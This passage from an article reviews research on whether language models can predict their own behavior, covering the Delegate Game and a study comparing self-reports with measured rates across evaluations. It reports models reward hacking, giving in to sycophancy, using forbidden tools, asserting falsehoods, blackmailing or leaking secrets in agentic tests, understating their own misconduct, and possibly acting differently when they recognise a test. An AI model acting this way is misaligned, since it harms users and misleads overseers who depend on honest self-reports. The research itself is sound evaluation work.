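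That is almost the same as the 0.32 in the earlier example, where the models had no self-knowledge and the benchmark was imperfect. The partial correlation can't distinguish these opposite situations, but matched items can help. After the same adjustment, verbal scores on questions about the model itself should also predict behavioral scores on matched items about another assistant if the remaining correlation comes from unmeasured general skill, but not if it comes from self-knowledge specific to the model.

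Adjustment can also create a misleading connection. Paulewicz, Siedlecka and Koculak (2020) showed this for research on how people monitor their own thinking in *Confounding in Studies on Metacognition*. Controlling for performance on the underlying task can fail to remove bias, and can even add it, unless the researcher makes strong assumptions about what causes what.

Controlling for a variable can introduce bias when two other variables both affect it. A model might get a high benchmark score because it reasons well, or because it knows when it is likely to be wrong and checks its work. Among models with the same score, those with more self-knowledge will then tend to be weaker reasoners. If the behavioral item also requires reasoning, adjusting for the benchmark score will make self-knowledge look less useful than it is.

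A tester needs to explain why a control variable belongs in the analysis. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* describes how researchers often write that they controlled for a variable and conclude that it can't have biased their results, though it may have.

### The Delegate Game

Ackerman's Delegate Game compares questions within one model. For each difficult question, the model can answer or hand it to a teammate, and the aim is to get as many right as possible between them. The prompt begins with 50 earlier questions that show how often the teammate was right. If the teammate was right 60% of the time, the model should delegate whenever its own chance of success is below 60%.

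Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions without a teammate. A model that knows which questions it can answer should delegate more of the ones it got wrong in that baseline test. But it could also do so by delegating questions that look hard, so he adjusted for visible signs of difficulty:

- the subject and human difficulty rating of each science question
- the topic of each factual question and the kind of answer it required, such as a number
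- the question's length and its percentage of characters that aren't letters
- the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would answer correctly, for models that reveal their answer probabilities

After these adjustments, many of the 17 models were still more likely to delegate questions they had got wrong than ones they had got right. The effect was weak. The highest partial correlation across the four sets of questions was 0.3, and few models showed the effect on every set. Newer models generally did better.

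Correctness is only a rough guide to the information a model has about its chances of answering correctly, because a model can be confident in a wrong answer or guess a right one. Ackerman therefore also used the entropy of the model's baseline answers, which measures how evenly its probability is spread across the options. Entropy is low when the model gives one option 97% and high when it gives each of four options 25%. The partial correlation between entropy and delegation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. This analysis covered only multiple-choice questions and models whose probabilities were available.

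### What limits the correlations

Ackerman chose partial correlation because its maximum is 1, but a model that rarely delegates can't get close to that when both measures are binary. If a model would get half the questions wrong and delegates 5% of all questions, the correlation is only 0.23 even if it would have got every delegated question wrong. This limit matters because some models were very reluctant to delegate, even to a teammate with a perfect record. Four OpenAI models played under four conditions each, and in 15 of those 16 cases they answered significantly more often than they should have. This shared habit also illustrates why related models aren't independent data points.

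Models also relied on misleading cues. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with better performance by that model. For instance, several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them. Together, the visible cues often predicted delegation at least as well as correctness or entropy did. The models seem to have relied partly on expectations about which questions would be hard.

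This affected how well the teams did. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for its team to be more accurate than either member alone, by 5.4 percentage points on multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on short-answer factual ones. Most teams did substantially worse than their better member would have done alone.

Models' decisions in the game still depended less on visible difficulty than their responses in simpler tests did. When Ackerman asked models directly how confident they were, their answers were usually more closely related to the visible cues, and less closely related to entropy, than their delegation decisions were. In a version without a teammate, where models could pass on a question, their decisions also depended more on how hard they thought the question would be for people.

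### Cues and shortcuts that remain

The list of visible cues is incomplete. An obscure name might make a model uncertain about its answer and also make it more likely to delegate, without the model assessing its own knowledge. Length, topic and answer type would capture little of this effect. The model's estimate of how many people would know the answer should capture more, but it is an imperfect measure of visible difficulty, so the problem that Westfall and Yarkoni describe applies here too.

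For example, suppose entropy and delegation correlate at 0.50 only because both depend equally on visible difficulty. If the control variables capture 60% of the variation in that difficulty, a false partial correlation of (0.50 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.29 will remain. With 400 questions the standard error is only about 0.05, so the result would be highly significant. Comparing questions within one model therefore doesn't correct for missing controls, even though it solves the problem of small samples.

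Some of the adjustments may also have removed self-knowledge. A model that correctly delegates chemistry questions because it knows it is bad at chemistry is using a fact about itself, but adjusting for subject removes this. Similarly, if a model judges a question hard for people partly because it is unsure of the answer itself, adjusting for the estimate of how many people would know the answer removes some of the model's knowledge of its own uncertainty. The partial correlations therefore mainly test whether a model can distinguish between questions that look about equally hard, and they could overstate or understate self-knowledge in general.

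A model could also delegate when uncertain without assessing its uncertainty. In the main game, the model replies with either an answer letter or a letter that means "delegate". Suppose it always gives the delegation letter a probability of 30%. If it is sure that the answer is B, B might get 60%, and the model answers B. If it is completely unsure, the four answers share the remaining 70% and get 17.5% each, so the model delegates.

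Ackerman tested this with a version in which the model first chose only whether to answer or delegate, and saw the question again if it chose to answer. For the models he tested, the correlations with entropy were smaller but generally remained, so competition between the letters can't be the whole explanation.

Other models' uncertainty about the same questions would be a useful additional control, because it would reflect many difficulty cues that no one had thought to list. The same approach works for questions about behavior, where a tester can calculate partial correlations that adjust for how other models behave.

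## One study that applies the controls together

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar combined this adjustment with a form of cross-prediction and with generic-subject questions, which ask about AI agents in general instead of the model itself. They used nine evaluations of behavior to compare 15 ways of predicting how often a model would do something. Six of the 12 entries in their pool are small or mid-sized models, such as Llama-3.3-70B. The other six come from three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each tested once with written reasoning off and once at low reasoning effort. The tests ran from June to August 2026.

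Blandfort and Pawar chose their settings on the development part of the data and wrote down 13 expected results before scoring any predictions on the held-out part. Nine came out as expected, one partly did, and three did not. Unless otherwise noted, the results below come from the held-out part.

### From one question to a score

The sycophancy evaluation uses MMLU exam questions from 57 subjects and holds out 23 of those subjects for the final test. For example, a model might correctly answer B to a law question, then switch to D when the user insists that the answer is D. If the model gets 15 of 20 law questions right and abandons 6 of those 15 answers under pressure, its measured sycophancy rate for law is 40%.

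For a self-report, the researchers describe the situation and ask in how many of 100 such cases the model would change its answer. For an item-informed prediction, they show the model one of the actual questions along with the user's objection, and ask how likely it is to change its answer. They repeat this for all 20 questions and average the replies. The cross-model mean for law is the rate at which the other models abandoned their correct answers.

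Suppose the results for four subjects were:

| Subject | Measured rate | Self-report | Item-informed prediction | Cross-model mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 10% | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Biology | 20% | 0% | 20% | 25% |
| Law | 40% | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Philosophy | 50% | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| Correlation with measured rate | | counted as 0 | 0.65 | 0.93 |

The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates. A model that answers 0% for every subject, as Llama-3.3-70B did in the development data, scores zero because its answers give no information about where it is more likely to back down. The score is unaffected by the overall level of the predictions. The item-informed predictions in the table average half the measured rate, but doubling them all would leave their score at 0.65.

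Blandfort and Pawar calculated a score for each model on each evaluation and averaged the scores. They left out 15 of the 108 combinations. In nine of these, the model did not show the behavior in any test condition, and in the other six, the measured rates were too noisy.

### How much there is to know about one model

A comparison between models can't reveal self-knowledge if all the models behave alike. For example, when *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name a tree, 95% of the answers were "oak".

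Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of a model's behavior is specific to it from *r*, the correlation between its measured rates and the cross-model mean, and *c*, the noise ceiling:

model-specific share = 1 − (*r* / *c*)²

Here *c*² is the share of the variation in measured rates that is real rather than random error, and *r*² is the share that the cross-model mean accounts for. *r*²/*c*² is therefore the share of the real variation that this model has in common with other models. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, the model-specific share is 1 − 0.36/0.81, or about 0.56.

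In that case, the cross-model mean scores 0.6 and a model with perfect self-knowledge would score 0.9, so self-knowledge could clearly improve the score. If *r* were 0.88 instead, the model-specific share would be only 0.04, and perfect self-knowledge would improve the score by just 0.02. A model's failure to beat the cross-model mean would then be almost no evidence about whether it knows itself.

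| Evaluation | Behavior | Self-report | Item-informed | Cross-model mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscrimEval | Treating people differently by age, sex or race in decisions such as loans | −0.11 | +0.26 | +0.31 |
| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.00 | +0.06 | +0.46 |
| Capability | Answering MMLU questions correctly | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.83 |
| Sycophancy | Abandoning a correct answer | +0.03 | +0.37 | +0.67 |
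| Reward hacking | Choosing an answer it believes is wrong because it earns more points | +0.02 | +0.29 | +0.89 |
| τ² policy | Breaking an airline's rules for a customer | +0.01 | +0.11 | −0.09 |
| τ² transfer | Handing a customer over to a person | +0.08 | +0.22 | +0.38 |
| MASK | Asserting something it doesn't believe | +0.08 | +0.20 | +0.73 |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.30 |
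| Average | | +0.04 | +0.24 | +0.53 |

On reward hacking and Capability, self-knowledge could add little to the cross-model mean. The failure of self-reports is more informative on DiscrimEval, where the estimated model-specific share is 0.76. The τ² policy evaluation has the highest estimated share but only seven test conditions, so a near-zero correlation for one model has a 95% interval from about −0.75 to 0.75.

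The estimate also depends on which models are in the pool. A habit that only DeepSeek models have will look mostly model-specific in a pool with one DeepSeek model and mostly shared in a pool full of them. The method for finding the noise ceiling probably inflates the estimate. Blandfort and Pawar simulated repeated measurements from the measured rates, which already contain random error, so the simulation treats some of that error as real variation. If the true ceiling in the worked example were 0.8 instead of 0.9, the model-specific share would be 0.44.

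*Machine individuality* (2026) also supports the idea that how much there is for a model to know about itself varies with the question. Models rated words on 14 scales, and individual models' reactions to particular words accounted for an average of 16.9% of the variation in ratings, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for association with gender.

Models also differ in stable ways when they carry out everyday tasks. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) profiled 18 models on 23 kinds of behavior, such as when they ask the user questions. About 90% of the time, a model's profile from half of the tasks was more similar to its own profile from the other half than to any other model's. Yet when 14 of the models chose their typical behavior from a list, their choices matched their most common behavior on only 50.9% of the 23 kinds, compared with 33.3% for random choices. Even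 the improvement over chance might come from knowing how assistants usually behave rather than from self-knowledge. A generic-subject question would help to separate the two.

### Taking the model out of the question

Blandfort and Pawar asked about the model itself and about "capable AI agents in general", both with and without the exact test items. The table shows the average correlation between the answers and the target model's behavior.

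| Source of the prediction | Description only | Exact items |
|---|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | +0.04 | +0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general | +0.16 | +0.28 |
| Other models, each asked about itself, averaged | +0.10 | +0.35 |

Seeing the items improved scores, but asking about the model itself did not. With the exact items, self-prediction scored 0.03 lower than the generic question in the paired comparison (95% interval from 0.10 lower to 0.03 higher), so any benefit from naming the model is probably small.

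The result for other models' answers is weaker evidence than it looks, because averaging gives the group an advantage, as it did in Moran and Whiting's study.

The cross-model mean did better than any of these methods, at 0.53, but it used other models' actual results on the same test, which an outside observer often lacks. To predict a model's behavior in an untested situation this way, a developer would first have to measure other models there. The generic question is the fairer comparison because it gives the same model the same information.

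A generic question might still do well because of how the test is worded. "How many of 100 AI agents would do this?" asks for a frequency, while "would you do this?" invites a statement of policy. The situation was also described to the model as "you", so it might have simulated itself even when the final question was about others. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar tested the six smaller models on development data, with the description rewritten in the third person and only the subject of the final question changed. Without the items, the scores were 0.07 for the self and 0.06 for a generic assistant. With the items, they were 0.37 and 0.38.

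They also tested whether the difference between a model's two answers reflected self-knowledge. Suppose a model predicts that it would give in on 20% of law questions and that AI agents in general would give in on 40%. If it knows itself, it should actually give in less than other models on law, and the gap should shrink or reverse in subjects where it gives in more. In four versions of this test, also on development data, the correlations between the predicted and actual differences ranged from −0.03 to +0.05, and none was distinguishable from zero.

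### Whose behavior the answers fit

Another check compares each model's item-informed answers with every model's behavior, without further training or averaging of forecasts from different models. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the behavior of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with that of other models, a self-advantage of only 0.02.

The self-advantages were higher on the development data, at 0.21 on PropensityBench and 0.17 on Capability, but fell to −0.11 and 0.03 on the held-out data. This was one of the three expected results that failed to appear. Without the held-out data, the development results could easily have been mistaken for evidence of limited self-knowledge.

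Some of the earlier advantage may have come from how models read the items. Blandfort and Pawar showed models Capability items from the development data and asked them to predict another named model's accuracy. The answers fitted the predictor's own accuracy (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). A model may use its own reaction to a question to predict how any model would do on it. That would produce a self-advantage even if the model could not tell which of its reactions were unusual, much as Song, Mahowald and Hu's similarity argument predicts.

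Giving models a record of their past behavior improved their predictions, but they still predicted their own behavior no better than other models did from the same record. In development data, each of the six smaller models read its own record and those of the other five. Predictions correlated with behavior at 0.24 when models read their own records and at 0.25 when they read others'.

The partial correlations are the study's best evidence for some self-knowledge. After adjustment for the cross-model mean, the partial correlation with behavior was 0.04 (interval −0.06 to 0.14) for self-reports and 0.12 (interval 0.05 to 0.20) for item-informed predictions. The latter was positive in 52 of 87 combinations of model and evaluation, and came mainly from sycophancy (0.21) and DiscrimEval (0.15).

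Better reading of the items could also explain this result. Suppose weak models in the pool give in on every hard question, while strong models give in only when the user's alternative is plausible. A strong model that reads the items can tell which subjects have plausible alternatives. Its forecasts will then add information to the pool's average, but any other strong reader could supply it too. Blandfort and Pawar therefore regard a positive partial correlation as necessary but not sufficient for self-knowledge. A tester could calculate the same partial correlation for answers about AI agents in general. If it were also about 0.12, the result could be explained without assuming that the models drew on anything specific to themselves.

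Self-descriptions also seem to contain little that another model can use. In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) had ten models describe themselves, placed each description in other models' prompts, and compared their choices with the original model's on 110 questions. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, a fresh copy of the original model scored 0.979 and unrelated models scored about 0.89. Adding the self-description did not raise the average score, and the upper bound on any gain was below 0.01. A list of the original model's actual answers raised the score to about 0.96, so the other models could use information in a prompt to match the original more closely. However, a description can be accurate but not detailed enough to determine particular choices.

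*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared models' questionnaire answers with people's ratings of the models' behavior. The correlation averaged 0.09 across five traits but was 0.40 for wordiness, so models may know more about some obvious features of their replies than about their behavior in general.

### Favorable bias in self-reports

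Because correlation ignores the overall level, Blandfort and Pawar also checked whether models made themselves look good. On the six evaluations that measure misconduct, models gave themselves rates that were on average 15 percentage points lower than those they gave AI agents in general. Seeing the exact items reduced the difference to 9 points. On Capability, where a high rate reflects well on the model, models that had only a description rated themselves 7 points higher than agents in general, so a habit of giving lower numbers for oneself can't explain both results.

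However, a lower answer isn't always less accurate. The table shows how far the average prediction was from the measured rate when models had only a description.

| Evaluation | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 8 points too low | 5 points too high |
| Reward hacking | 2 points too low | 31 points too high |
| MASK | 34 points too low | 19 points too low |
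| PropensityBench | 42 points too low | 35 points too low |

Across all nine evaluations, individual predictions missed the measured rate by an average of 25 points when models were asked about themselves and 27 when they were asked about agents in general. With the exact items, the averages were 23 and 24. Asking about agents in general removed much of the tendency to understate misconduct but did not make individual predictions more accurate. Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison of the two questions after seeing the test results, so its findings are less secure than those from the analyses they had specified in advance.

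*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) found a similar gap between models' self-reports and their behavior. The 24 models it tested rated their own altruism at 77.5% on average but behaved altruistically 65.6% of the time. They could be overrating themselves in particular or AI systems in general, and a generic question can help distinguish the two.

Models might also know their tendencies but decline to admit them. In development tests, Blandfort and Pawar tried a survey method that lets respondents avoid admitting anything directly. The model gives only the number of behaviors on a list that it would engage in, and the researchers compare the average counts for lists with and without the sensitive behavior. If adding that behavior raises the average from 1.2 to 1.5, the implied rate is 30%. Across six models and four evaluations, the correlation between these estimates and behavior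 averaged zero.

Denial affected some answers in the development tests. One Gemini model's average prediction for the reward-hacking test fell from 75% to zero when a fuller description made clear that the behavior meant picking a wrong answer for points. When asked about PropensityBench in slang and reassured that models do this all the time, one model gave informative answers, but the others did not. These checks make widespread concealment less likely, but they can't rule out that a model misreports consistently.

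### What changes in frontier models

Blandfort and Pawar compared frontier and smaller models on four evaluations that don't involve long tasks. The frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.17. Before the test, the researchers had hoped to rule out an improvement of 0.05 or more, but the interval was too wide to do so.

Across the 12 entries, self-report scores correlated with MMLU accuracy at 0.48, which wasn't statistically significant (p ≈ 0.12). The entries cover only nine models because three appear twice, and a larger pool might reveal a real trend in self-reports. For item-informed predictions, the correlation with accuracy was only 0.04.

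Written reasoning improved item-informed predictions for two of the three frontier models, but it improved their answers about AI agents in general even more. GPT-5.5 gained 0.06 on questions about itself and 0.26 on generic ones, while DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 0.19 and 0.28. Claude Sonnet 5 got slightly worse on both. Reasoning seems to have helped these two models work through the items rather than recognize what was distinctive about themselves.

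Higher reasoning effort might change this, since the model could work through the whole exchange before making its forecast. The improvement would count as self-knowledge only if it were larger on questions about the model than on generic ones.

Some of the tests also didn't work on the frontier models because the models behaved too well. GPT-5.5 never used a forbidden tool in the held-out PropensityBench conditions, with or without reasoning, and it predicted that it never would. This prediction was correct, but the scoring excludes it because a correlation can't be calculated without variation. It would be weak evidence of self-knowledge anyway, because every model in the pool made the same prediction, including those that did use the tools. The frontier models may also have recognized that they were being tested, and they could behave differently in ordinary use.

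### How training changes the behavior it describes

Models might be able to learn self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own answers to yes-or-no questions about themselves. They then measured each model's bias toward "yes" by comparing how often it endorsed a behavior when that meant answering "yes" with how often it did so when that meant answering "no".

Training raised the correlation between Llama-3.3-70B's predicted and measured bias on unfamiliar categories of questions from 0.46 to at least 0.74, whether the predictions were compared with its behavior before or after training. But training also shifted the bias itself by an average of 27 percentage points. A model trained on its old behavior may therefore end up with an outdated description of itself, and training it again on the new behavior could cause another shift. The shift was much smaller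 for Gemma-4-31B (5 points) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (4 points).

Training can also make a model easier for anyone to predict. In the development data, Llama's self-report score on DiscrimEval rose by 0.22 after training. The cross-model mean's score for Llama also rose, by 0.13, even though it uses no information from Llama, because Llama had become more like the other models. The difference of 0.09 might reflect self-knowledge. This difference was positive for all four models and largest for Gemma, at 0.29, but there was no consistent improvement on Capability or sycophancy.

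### Why a rate is harder to predict than an answer

These results can seem to conflict with those of Binder and colleagues, whose models learned to predict properties of their own individual answers better than another model could. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether that skill carries over to rates by training four models in a similar way on 30,000 examples. They measured accuracy on types of prompts left out of training, and measured the correlations on development data.

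| Model | Accuracy on single answers, before and after | Correlation of self-reported rates, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | +0.18 → +0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | +0.13 → +0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | +0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | +0.02 → +0.04 |

All four models became better at predicting single answers, but their reports about rates hardly changed. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that when a model reads a prompt, its internal activity already contains information about the answer it would give, so training only has to teach the model to report it. A rate depends on what the model would do in many separate conversations, and its activity while it reads one question may not summarize them. In that case, training could teach the model facts about particular kinds of question without giving it a general ability to judge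 its own tendencies. This is a hypothesis, since the study didn't examine internal activity.

The two skills also require a model to distinguish different things. Suppose a model gives in on 30% of law questions and 40% of biology questions, with equal numbers of each. If it predicts that it will never give in, it will be right on 65% of the questions, even if it doesn't know which subject makes it more likely to give in.

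Even running the model on similar situations does not guarantee a good forecast. Blandfort and Pawar had another model write scenarios from a general description of each test, then measured what the target model did in them. The resulting rates had an average correlation of only 0.14 with its behavior on the real test, though the correlation was 0.56 on the agentic misalignment scenarios. Predicting a rate requires knowing both which situations will come up and how the model would respond to them.

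Item-informed questions remove much of that difficulty on short tests, because the model sees the actual situations and judges them separately. On long tasks it sees only the opening, so a forecast may be poor because it is hard to foresee what the user and the software will do next. Blandfort and Pawar propose two experiments to locate the remaining problem. The first would test whether models have trouble combining cases, by comparing separate forecasts for each item with a single forecast made after seeing all the items. The second would have the model write out its response to an item before forecasting its behavior. If that improved the forecasts, models may be able to simulate themselves but do so only when asked.
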